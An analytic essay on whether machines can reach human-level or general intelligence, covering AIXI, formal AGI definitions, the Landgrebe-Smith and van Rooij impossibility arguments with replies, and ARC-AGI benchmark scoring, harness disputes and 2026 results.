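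An AIXI built on such a machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

I̶t is fair to reply that these machines are contrived.

Leike and Hutter themselves call these rigged machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring short translation programs between machines doesn't clearly solve the problem. A rigged machine that keeps AIXI following a prescribed policy until its expected future reward falls below 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

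AIXI has other weaknesses as an ideal agent. It explores too little to correct bad initial assumptions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a limit-computable agent that explores more, and whose average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero. Leike and Hutter doubt that a vanishing shortfall is a good standard, because an agent that meets it has to try actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be damaging or dangerous. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI's predictions may never become accurate if its environment contains other AIXI agents. AIXI considers only environments that meet a certain standard of computability, and an environment with another AIXI in it may not.

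### Certifying AGI

The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula amount to a choice of which tasks matter most. Majumdar makes this choice explicit by defining AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a scoring rule, and a budget of computing power, memory, time, practice and tool use.

Relative to these, the agent must meet nine conditions. It has to succeed on nearly all tasks drawn from the distribution, adapt to a new task within a limited number of attempts, benefit from earlier tasks, combine its skills, and cope with small changes to a task. It must also pursue goals without being reprogrammed for each one, do better with tools than without, judge its own chances of success accurately, and respect stated constraints. The condition on tools is odd, because an agent that scored perfectly without tools could not do better with them and would therefore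 fail.

In a theorem about certification, Majumdar argues from Rice's theorem that no procedure can read an agent's code and always give an answer about whether the agent is AGI, with the answer being right for every agent within the budget. The argument assumes that every agent and task has a finite description that a universal program can simulate, and that being AGI depends only on an agent's behavior. It also assumes that at least one agent within the budget is AGI and at least one is not.

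Because of that last assumption, the theorem cannot show that AGI is impossible. If no agent could qualify, certification would be easy, since a procedure that always answered "no" would always be right.

Majumdar applies Rice's theorem to agents with finite budgets by treating an agent that exceeds its budget as a program that never finishes. A tester could avoid this problem by stopping the agent at that point and recording a failure.

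Even if the theorem holds, testers can still gather good evidence about one system by random sampling. Legg and Hutter compare measuring intelligence to testing for randomness. Statisticians cannot prove in general that a sequence has no hidden pattern, but they can test it for many kinds of pattern. Passing those tests is evidence that the sequence is random, though never conclusive evidence, because the tests may have missed a pattern.

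Another of Majumdar's theorems supports using random samples. It sets an upper limit on the expected gap between an agent's average score on a sample of tasks and its true average, and that limit is zero if the agent has learned nothing from the sample.

Majumdar also argues that no finite test can give the right verdict for every possible distribution. The proof adds to the distribution a task that the agent fails, and relies on the chance that the sample will miss it. But if the definition tolerates 5 percent failures, the added task must make up more than 5 percent of the distribution to change the verdict, and a sample of 100 tasks would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Borderline cases remain a problem, as ties do for AIXI, because no sample of fixed size can reliably distinguish a failure rate of 5 percent from one of 5.001 percent. A tester can deal with this by reporting a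 margin of error.

Researchers have also tried to turn the theory into tests. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random, running an agent in them, and weighting its scores by the length of each environment's program. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, takes a related approach to current AI models. Its test measures how well a model compresses and predicts patterns of increasing complexity. It has no maximum difficulty and avoids questions with expected human answers. Such a test can compare systems without computing AIXI's score, although its designers still have to choose the patterns.

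### Physical limits

AIXI is a mathematical limit, but real machines also face physical limits. In *The Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis* (2025), the neurosurgeon Jeff Arle argues that physical and computational constraints put a ceiling on intelligence, including that of AGI. In his blog post *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey makes a similar case. He thinks there may be only a finite number of things to know, and points out that physics already limits speed and the information anyone can extract from a system.

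Some ceiling of this kind very probably exists, and what matters for AGI is how high it is. Brains obey the same physics as computers, so a limit on all physical systems must be at least as high as the human level. In some respects it is far higher. For example, nerve signals travel at roughly 100 meters per second at best, while light is about three million times faster.

Howey's main example also points to a ceiling above human level. Chess engines overtook the best human players, and their improvement then slowed at a rating somewhat over 3,500. Howey puts the human limit at around 3,000. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 500 points higher should score about 95 percent. The engines' improvement may also be slowing because no player can do better than perfect play. Howey expects AI in general to level off "at some multiple beyond us", which would mean that machines pass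 the human level before they reach the ceiling.

### The maximum and the human level

Human-level intelligence may be reachable even if the maximum is not, because people are below the maximum too. They forget things, make mistakes in long calculations, and lose to chess programs. The curve C(t) approaches 100, the level of an ideal agent, without reaching it. If people were at 60, the curve would pass their level after 1.3 years.

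Leike and Hutter's approximation result implies that if a person scores below AIXI on some reference machine, some computable agent scores higher than the person on that machine. This holds even if the brain does something no computer can, because the result also applies to incomputable policies. Over a finite time, with a finite number of possible inputs and actions, a large enough table can match anything a person does. That shows only that a suitable program exists. A table covering a human life would be far too big to build, and the theorem doesn't help find a smaller program that does the same job.

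The proofs do rule out AGI if "general" means able to solve every problem. Majumdar points out that such a machine would have to solve problems that no algorithm can, such as deciding for every program whether it will stop. But a definition like IBM's, which requires a machine to match people at any task, is much less demanding, since people can't solve all of those problems either. Majumdar similarly objects to "human-level" as a definition because people are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and don't meet any formal standard of generality.

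AIXI therefore fits the guiding-ideal version of the claim well. Leike and Hutter write that it "can only serve as an ideal", though it has inspired some impressive applications. It does not support the levelling-off version for a threshold at the human level. Legg and Hutter do not treat it as a barrier. In a paper with Genewein and other colleagues, they expect there to be room between human-level AGI and universal AI for systems more capable than large organizations of people. A proof that machines can never reach the human level would have to address people's actual abilities or the difficulty of finding a program that matches them, as two other arguments try to do.

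## Two arguments that machines can never reach human-level intelligence

Two arguments address whether machines can reach human-level intelligence, a question the proofs about AIXI leave open. The first holds that nobody can obtain the mathematical models a machine would need to match people. The second grants that a suitable program exists, but holds that finding it by learning from human behavior would take more time and data than anyone could supply.

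### The argument from complex systems

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith made their case in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and restated it in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. It has four premises:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics cannot adequately model the behavior of complex systems.
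3. Computers can run only mathematical models.
4. A machine could match human intelligence only by running an adequate model of the system that produces it.

If all four are true, no computer will ever match human intelligence. The last premise is easy to overlook. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in the book that a software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system" is the "only way" to engineer such a machine, in a passage quoted by Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*

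In a complex system, as Landgrebe and Smith use the term, the parts change one another's behavior, energy keeps flowing in and out, and even the set of possible states changes over time. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behavior can be captured in explicit equations. A language model with billions of parameters is complicated, but they count it as a logic system.

Landgrebe and Smith argue as materialists. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they say that a brain's dynamics might well be computable if somebody knew the equations and the starting conditions, but that nobody can obtain these. An exact simulation would need the initial quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the environment that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. They also accept that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous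 function on a bounded domain. But this theorem, like the giant lookup table that comes close to AIXI, shows only that a suitable program exists, not that training will find it.

### Non-ergodic processes

Much of the formal case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. *Why machines will still not rule the world* illustrates a non-ergodic process with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player's wealth shrinks by about 5 percent a round if they win half the time, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949.

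If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the expected wealth is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average. Someone who knew only that average would badly misjudge any one player's outcome.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. Developers estimate a model's future errors from its errors on past data, which works if past and future data come from the same fixed distribution. People and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data do not cover, so a model with a low error rate in training may still perform badly later.

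That is true, but the lack of a guarantee does not make failure certain. Non-ergodicity alone also doesn't put a process beyond mathematics, since two lines of algebra describe the gamble completely. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example does not carry over to real complex systems. Their argument must then rest on the other properties of complex systems, and the paper contains no proof that those properties make adequate models impossible.

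People also have to act in a changing world with limited experience. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond suitably to such situations without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. As materialists, though, they must think that some physical mechanism produces this ability. They would need to show that engineers can never build another mechanism that responds well enough.

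### What the 2026 paper adds about benchmarks

The 2026 paper also disputes that rising benchmark scores are evidence of general intelligence. One of its main examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the top systems scored near 80 percent. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on this benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. They also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

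Memorized solutions make scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which makes scores too low. A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes code that was never public. Leading models scored about 23 percent on it at its release, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gap is partly due to the new tasks being longer and harder.

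They conclude that a compromised benchmark can't establish whether a machine has an ability, so bad benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible. They then predict, more boldly, that constantly renewed tests will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) This prediction can be checked now, unlike the claim about all future machines.

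### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". The word may mean that nobody knows a mathematical method for modeling complex systems, or that no such method could exist. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim but support only the weaker one. They repeatedly write that no "existing" or "known" kind of mathematics is adequate.

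The book cites the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, and the proof derives a contradiction from assuming that one can. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from the existence of AGI. They argue instead that AGI would require a mathematical discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled out such a discovery. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. Landgrebe and Smith don't supply a proof in the 2026 paper either, and write only that they "do not think" the human mind can create the necessary mathematics.

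Rapaport also doubts that AGI requires a complete model of the brain. Any agent, human or artificial, has to ignore most of what happens around it. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas in the balloon would fly worse than one who knew only its temperature and pressure. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport asks instead whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, whose reliability can't be proven mathematically either.

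Landgrebe and Smith deny that they are asking for perfection. They say nobody knows how to model, at any level of exactness, the way even a parrot masters a new situation. They accept partial models, such as those that let language models produce mostly correct syntax. But they claim in their book that approximations of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality".

This is a good reason not to expect a machine to predict what a particular person will be doing next year, but acting intelligently is a different task. A driver checks the road every second and corrects course rather than working out the next hour of traffic in advance, so small errors have little time to grow. People also hold conversations without being able to predict one another's sentences.

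Rapaport's reply defeats the claim that there is a mathematical proof, but it doesn't show that anyone will find a good enough model. He suggests that an incomplete model might get a machine within the range of human abilities, or "perhaps asymptotically close to" it. In 2023 he thought language models lacked real understanding and would have to be combined with other methods, including explicit reasoning about common sense.

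### A theorem about learning human behavior

The second argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program behaves like a person. They ask how hard it would be to find such a program by machine learning.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behavior as time allows from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, described by a string of up to n bits, with a behavior. B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s contains those that people might show in situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, that meets this condition:

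Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program behaves appropriately in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above that rate. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. For example, if one of four possible behaviors is appropriate, guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. With n = 100 and d = 1, the program would need to succeed only 26 percent of the time.

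The engineer's other conditions are also generous. The data contain no errors, the engineer may use any present or future learning method, and a good enough program is guaranteed to exist. The method needs to succeed only with some small probability, which may shrink with n in the same way as the margin.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a solver receives random examples of an n-bit string x paired with a single bit y. Either some short, efficient program predicts y perfectly from x, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the solver has to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

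Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast solution to the engineer's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method exists. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as the situation and y as the behavior.
2. Run the method many times and test each resulting program on new examples.
3. Keep the program with the best score. If it clearly beats a coin flip, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

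This procedure would be fast and would almost always be right, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no fast learning method can exist.

A method is "fast" here if it solves every case of a problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. A problem is tractable if it has such a method. The engineer's problem is NP-hard, and nearly all experts believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method. The table compares n³ with 2^n, a typical rate of growth for a hard problem, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

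| Length of situation, n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

The two are about equally fast for very short situations, so early success is weak evidence of what will happen later. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call the systems that seem human-like "decoys". They argue that building perception, language and reasoning separately would not help, because if engineers could quickly build the parts and put them together, they would have a fast solution to the whole problem.

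The theorem has sometimes been overstated. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, a repost of the press release, van Rooij calls creating AGI with human-level cognition "impossible", but the theorem concerns how hard it is to find a program that is assumed to exist.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts Hirahara's result but argues that the proof uses D in two senses. The problem description defines D as the distribution of human behavior, but the proof lets it be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution, but not whether human behavior can be learned. Computer scientists have long known that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples.

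If the proof worked as intended, one could replace "human behavior" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, and the same mathematics would show that learning those labels is intractable. Yet neural networks learned to label those photographs more than a decade ago. A similar substitution would show that it is intractable to learn whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level, which is a trivial task.

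A general problem can be hard even though many particular cases are easy. Networks for images succeed because their design suits the structure of natural images, an example of what researchers call an inductive bias. Human behavior also has a lot of structure. Children learn within a few years to act like the people around them, presumably because they start with suitable biases. Engineers may not find biases that work as well, but the theorem doesn't show that they can't.

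Van Rooij could point out that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy considers this answer and replies that the restriction is far too weak, because it still allows data scrambled by a cryptographic function, which a computer can easily produce but no known method can learn to predict.

One might also argue that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behavior must include some unlearnable cases. For instance, if a person encrypts messages with a secret random key, nobody could learn to predict them. Guerzhoy finds such cases uninteresting, and another person couldn't predict the messages either. A few hard cases wouldn't make the engineer's problem hard, because the program only needs to beat guessing on average.

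This objection seems decisive against applying the theorem to AGI. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts such arguments by the computational limit they invoke, also uses the theorem as an example of a flawed proof. Guerzhoy does not claim to show that learning human behavior is tractable. A correct proof that it is intractable would need a precise mathematical description of human behavior, which nobody has.

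### The record of 2026

In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. This is consistent with Landgrebe and Smith's premises. Mathematical proofs follow fixed rules, so finding one seems to be work within a logic system, like playing chess. But the result is strong evidence against their prediction about unfamiliar text, because no training data contained a proof of the hypothesis. They could reply that the AI only recombined familiar patterns, but human proofs also build on familiar mathematics.

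The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is also consistent with the result, since it concerns imitating people, not solving problems. A machine could surpass every mathematician without thinking or behaving like one. This limits how far the theorem could apply to AGI under definitions that require only human-level performance.

The Riemann proof does, however, illustrate Guerzhoy's point that hard problems can have easier cases. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of a given length is NP-hard in general, but AI still found a proof of one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

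Robots are a more direct test of Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because they have to deal with physical surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith argue in the new edition of their book that machines can't acquire practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill that guides much of what people do, because nobody could ever collect suitable training data. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

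That is impressive for a model not designed as a robot controller, but it is weak evidence against Landgrebe and Smith, because a simulated world runs on explicit equations, which makes it a logic system in their sense. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a trial in a real factory, where a humanoid picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success, but a production line is far more predictable than a street.

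Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million miles, its driverless cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. By Rapaport's standard, the cars succeed without a perfect model. But California barred them from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure, the sort of unusual situation that Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to mishandle. The cars also do only one job, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument allows for such narrow AI.

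Landgrebe and Smith's argument is harder to defend for conversation. They wrote in 2022 that it was "impossible to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Yet Jones and Bergen's judges picked GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 over real people more often than not. These results don't cover every conversation, but they show that a network can learn far more of human conversation than Landgrebe and Smith suggested.

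Landgrebe and Smith's premises clearly rule out a machine that copes with unfamiliar situations as well as people do. Their examples include looking after young children in a playground and answering a heckler with a witty reply. A general-purpose robot that could reliably look after children in playgrounds it had never seen would refute the premises, but none of these results comes close to that.

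Van Rooij and colleagues rule out much more. They write that existing AI systems fail even the low standard in their theorem, but this is hard to believe for written conversation. Almost every random string of characters is an absurd reply, so guessing almost never succeeds. A chatbot that replied sensibly 1 percent of the time would beat guessing by a clear margin. Success with conversations of ordinary length counts against their claim about existing systems, though it can't refute a theorem about what happens as n grows without limit.

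### If the arguments were sound

If Landgrebe and Smith were right, AI could keep improving in mathematics, programming and other work with stable rules, but it would level off below the human level in open-ended situations. Each new generation would probably handle truly unfamiliar events about as badly as the last. AI's average score over many tasks might still come very close to a person's, but more computing power would not close the remaining gap, because that would require a model that nobody can obtain.

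If the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues applied to human behavior, it would not set a fixed ceiling. Engineers could handle longer and more complicated situations by using more compute, but the amount needed would grow without bound. Suppose that it doubled with each additional bit in the situation. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, engineers could then handle about 3.3 more bits each year. Going from situations of 100 bits to 1,000 bits would take about 270 years.

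A thousand bits holds about 125 characters of ordinary text. Language models already respond sensibly to prompts thousands of times longer, so the resources needed to learn from human writing cannot grow at anything like this rate.

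## ARC-AGI: a test that is replaced each time it is solved

Landgrebe and Smith predicted that constantly renewed tests would show that machines cannot handle anything absent from their training data. ARC-AGI is a series of tests built on a similar principle. Its official puzzles and games are meant to be new to the AI systems that attempt them, and people can solve them without preparation. Its designers make a new version when AI catches up with the old one, which has now happened three times, most recently in under six months. The designers still say AGI has not arrived, and they are working on a fourth version.

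### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough programming or training data. Deep Blue excelled at chess but could learn nothing else. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) takes this view of AGI, describing it as a system that can efficiently learn skills and solve problems "for which it was neither explicitly designed nor trained".

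Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and repeats this definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Because the definition says "any" skill, a machine would fall short if people could learn even one skill more efficiently than it could.

No test can cover every human skill, so ARC Prize looks for skills that machines still learn badly and measures the "residual gap" between machines and people on those. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". The definition of AGI stays the same while the tests change. A system that people clearly outperform on any version isn't AGI by this definition, but a perfect score on one version shows only that any remaining gaps are in skills it doesn't test.

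### A puzzle and a game

In one puzzle from the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each input is a three-by-three grid with some cells colored, and each output is a nine-by-nine grid. The solver sees several examples and has to find the rule, which is that each colored cell in the input becomes a copy of the whole input in the output, and everything else stays blank. The solver then has two attempts at applying the rule to a new input. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles assume only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, that children typically acquire before age four.

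ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead. In one called cd82, the player controls a container of paint and has to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner, which requires turning the container the right way before dipping it. Nobody tells the player any of this, including the goal. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

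AI models failed at it in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key turned the container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook it for a game about sand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* also describes a game in which Opus cleared the first level in 37 moves with a wrong theory of what clicking did. Opus kept the theory and got stuck on the second level.

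ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the AI's moves with those of the median person who completed it, as it explains in *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25 percent for the level. It can earn slightly more than 100 percent by using fewer moves than the person, but not enough to make up for skipping levels. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Suppose that people need 10 moves for each level of a five-level game. An AI takes 10 moves on each of the first two levels, takes 20 on each of the next two, and fails the last. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 32 percent, although it completed four of the five levels.

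Low scores can therefore understate what a system can do. A commenter on GreaterWrong, momom2, objects that the metric lowers the score for any performance below the human level and doesn't show any above it, making it close to a pass-or-fail mark. ARC Prize has already changed the human baseline once, from the second-best person on each level to the median, because one lucky run could set the standard. The change made the test slightly easier for both people and AI.

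### The scores

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Human results | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | At least two people solved every puzzle | At least two people finished every game |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds a puzzle | 5 minutes a puzzle | 7 minutes a game |
| Early AI score | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 24% (contest winner, November 2025) | 0.5% (best model, March 2026) |
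| A score above 85% | 87.5% (December 2024) | 89.2% (by June 2026) | 99.9% (September 2026) |
| Best score by November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The scores from June 2026 onward come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists models by date but does not include the harness each one used.

For several years, language models' progress on ARC-AGI-1 seemed to be levelling off. Their scores rose from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison 2024). At that rate, they would have needed decades to reach a high score. Then OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power.

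ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but used puzzles with several interacting rules. The best commercial model in December 2025 scored 37.6 percent, and seven months later GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 percent. Some of this rise may come from familiarity with the format. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt used numbers for the colors and did not mention ARC, yet the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Chollet and colleagues infer that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. They couldn't tell how much this had helped, or whether the developers had intended it.

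ARC Prize tried to prevent this in the third version by making its private games deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26 percent at launch on March 25, and the best model scored 0.5 percent under the relaxed scoring rules. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent on July 9, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on July 24. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 2 amid public claims about AGI, scored 99.9 percent, and GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent on November 17.

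### How Astra did it

ARC Prize tested Astra on the 55 "semi-private" games, which it withholds from the public but shows to commercial models through their developers' servers. It used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarize long histories. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before each move.

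| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
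| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected performance, and even the worst result was far better than the best one with the Standard harness. More reasoning also lowered the cost, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. Oddly, Astra did better under the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with no hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

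In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, which makes it harder to beat. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep separating people from AI even after AI learned to finish the games. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, its report on a trial in the summer of 2025, described "a clear divide" between the two on this measure. After testing Astra, ARC Prize concluded that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

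Astra's notes help explain the difference from the spring. Opus 4.7 had trouble turning observations into general rules. Astra invented a compact shorthand as it played, used it to record the rules, the positions of objects and its unfinished plans, and then worked out sequences of moves from these notes.

These results also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unfamiliar material, since Astra had to work out the rules of private games by playing them. A developer could make the private games more familiar to a model by training it on thousands of games of the same general type. But the mechanics would still differ from game to game, and Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to fail because of such differences. The results don't refute their broader argument, because the games have fixed rules and so are still logic systems in their sense.

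Whether Astra learned "as efficiently as a human" depends on which resource the testers count. The technical paper lists data, time, computing power and risk, but uses the number of moves to stand for all of them. Astra passed by that measure but not on cost. The adapter run at high effort cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The number of moves also leaves out everything a player learned before the game. Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it would fail Bach's standard, which requires a machine to learn from less than people do.

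### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize originally used only the minimal harness for its official scores, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the work people had put into preparing it for particular games. It had seen a custom harness from Duke University raise the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one game but leave it at 0 in another game.

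Later custom harnesses did better still. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reached about 99 percent, but on the easier public games, and they used another model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score.

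OpenAI raised a different objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), arguing that the minimal harness distorted the results. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes the record when it grows too long. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much output as before.

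ARC Prize responded by reporting both kinds of result. It defends the Standard harness by arguing that a common interface allows fair comparisons between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without more help.

OpenAI has the better argument on the comparison with people. A human player remembers what they were thinking a move ago, and a game that erased that memory a few hundred times would not be a fair test of their intelligence. The two settings are also not specific to ARC's games, unlike a harness built to play them. The Standard harness measures how well a model can manage with only its own notes, but failing for lack of memory does not show that a model learns slowly.

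The choice of harness has also led to some misleading comparisons. Many reports said that scores rose from 7.8 percent with GPT-5.6 to 99.9 percent with Astra, but *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two figures come from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous gain for two months. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) claims that OpenAI's settings raised GPT-5.6's score from 7.8 to 38.3 percent, but those scores come from different sets of games.

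ARC-AGI-3 isn't yet saturated under the Standard harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent with the adapter but 70.3 percent without it. Claude Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness with 81.2 percent. Anyone who accepts only that harness can still say that ARC-AGI-3 has not been beaten, but scores are rising so fast that this may soon change.

### The 2026 competition

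ARC Prize also runs a yearly contest for programs that work without an internet connection on limited hardware. Teams must publish their code to win money. In the results of December 4, 2026, four teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the mark ARC Prize set for its Grand Prize. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 percent, compared with 24 percent for the previous year's winner. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, and nobody claimed the $700,000 prize for a perfect score.

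*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on a freely available language model, compressed to run on one to four graphics processors. For the games, the system tests its guesses a few moves at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files it can read later. Its scores on the contest's public leaderboards were 87.22 percent for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these scores to many separate improvements, none of them decisive.

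These scores are poor evidence of general intelligence by ARC Prize's standards, because the teams designed their systems for this test. The scores do show that a high score no longer requires a leading company's private model or servers.

### What counts as easy for people

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes them all. Players completed the game in 145 of the 342 attempts that ARC Prize has published for the 25 public games, or 42 percent. Only ten of these games were completed by at least half of the people who tried them, and the hardest was completed by two of 14. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public set, and the private games are harder.

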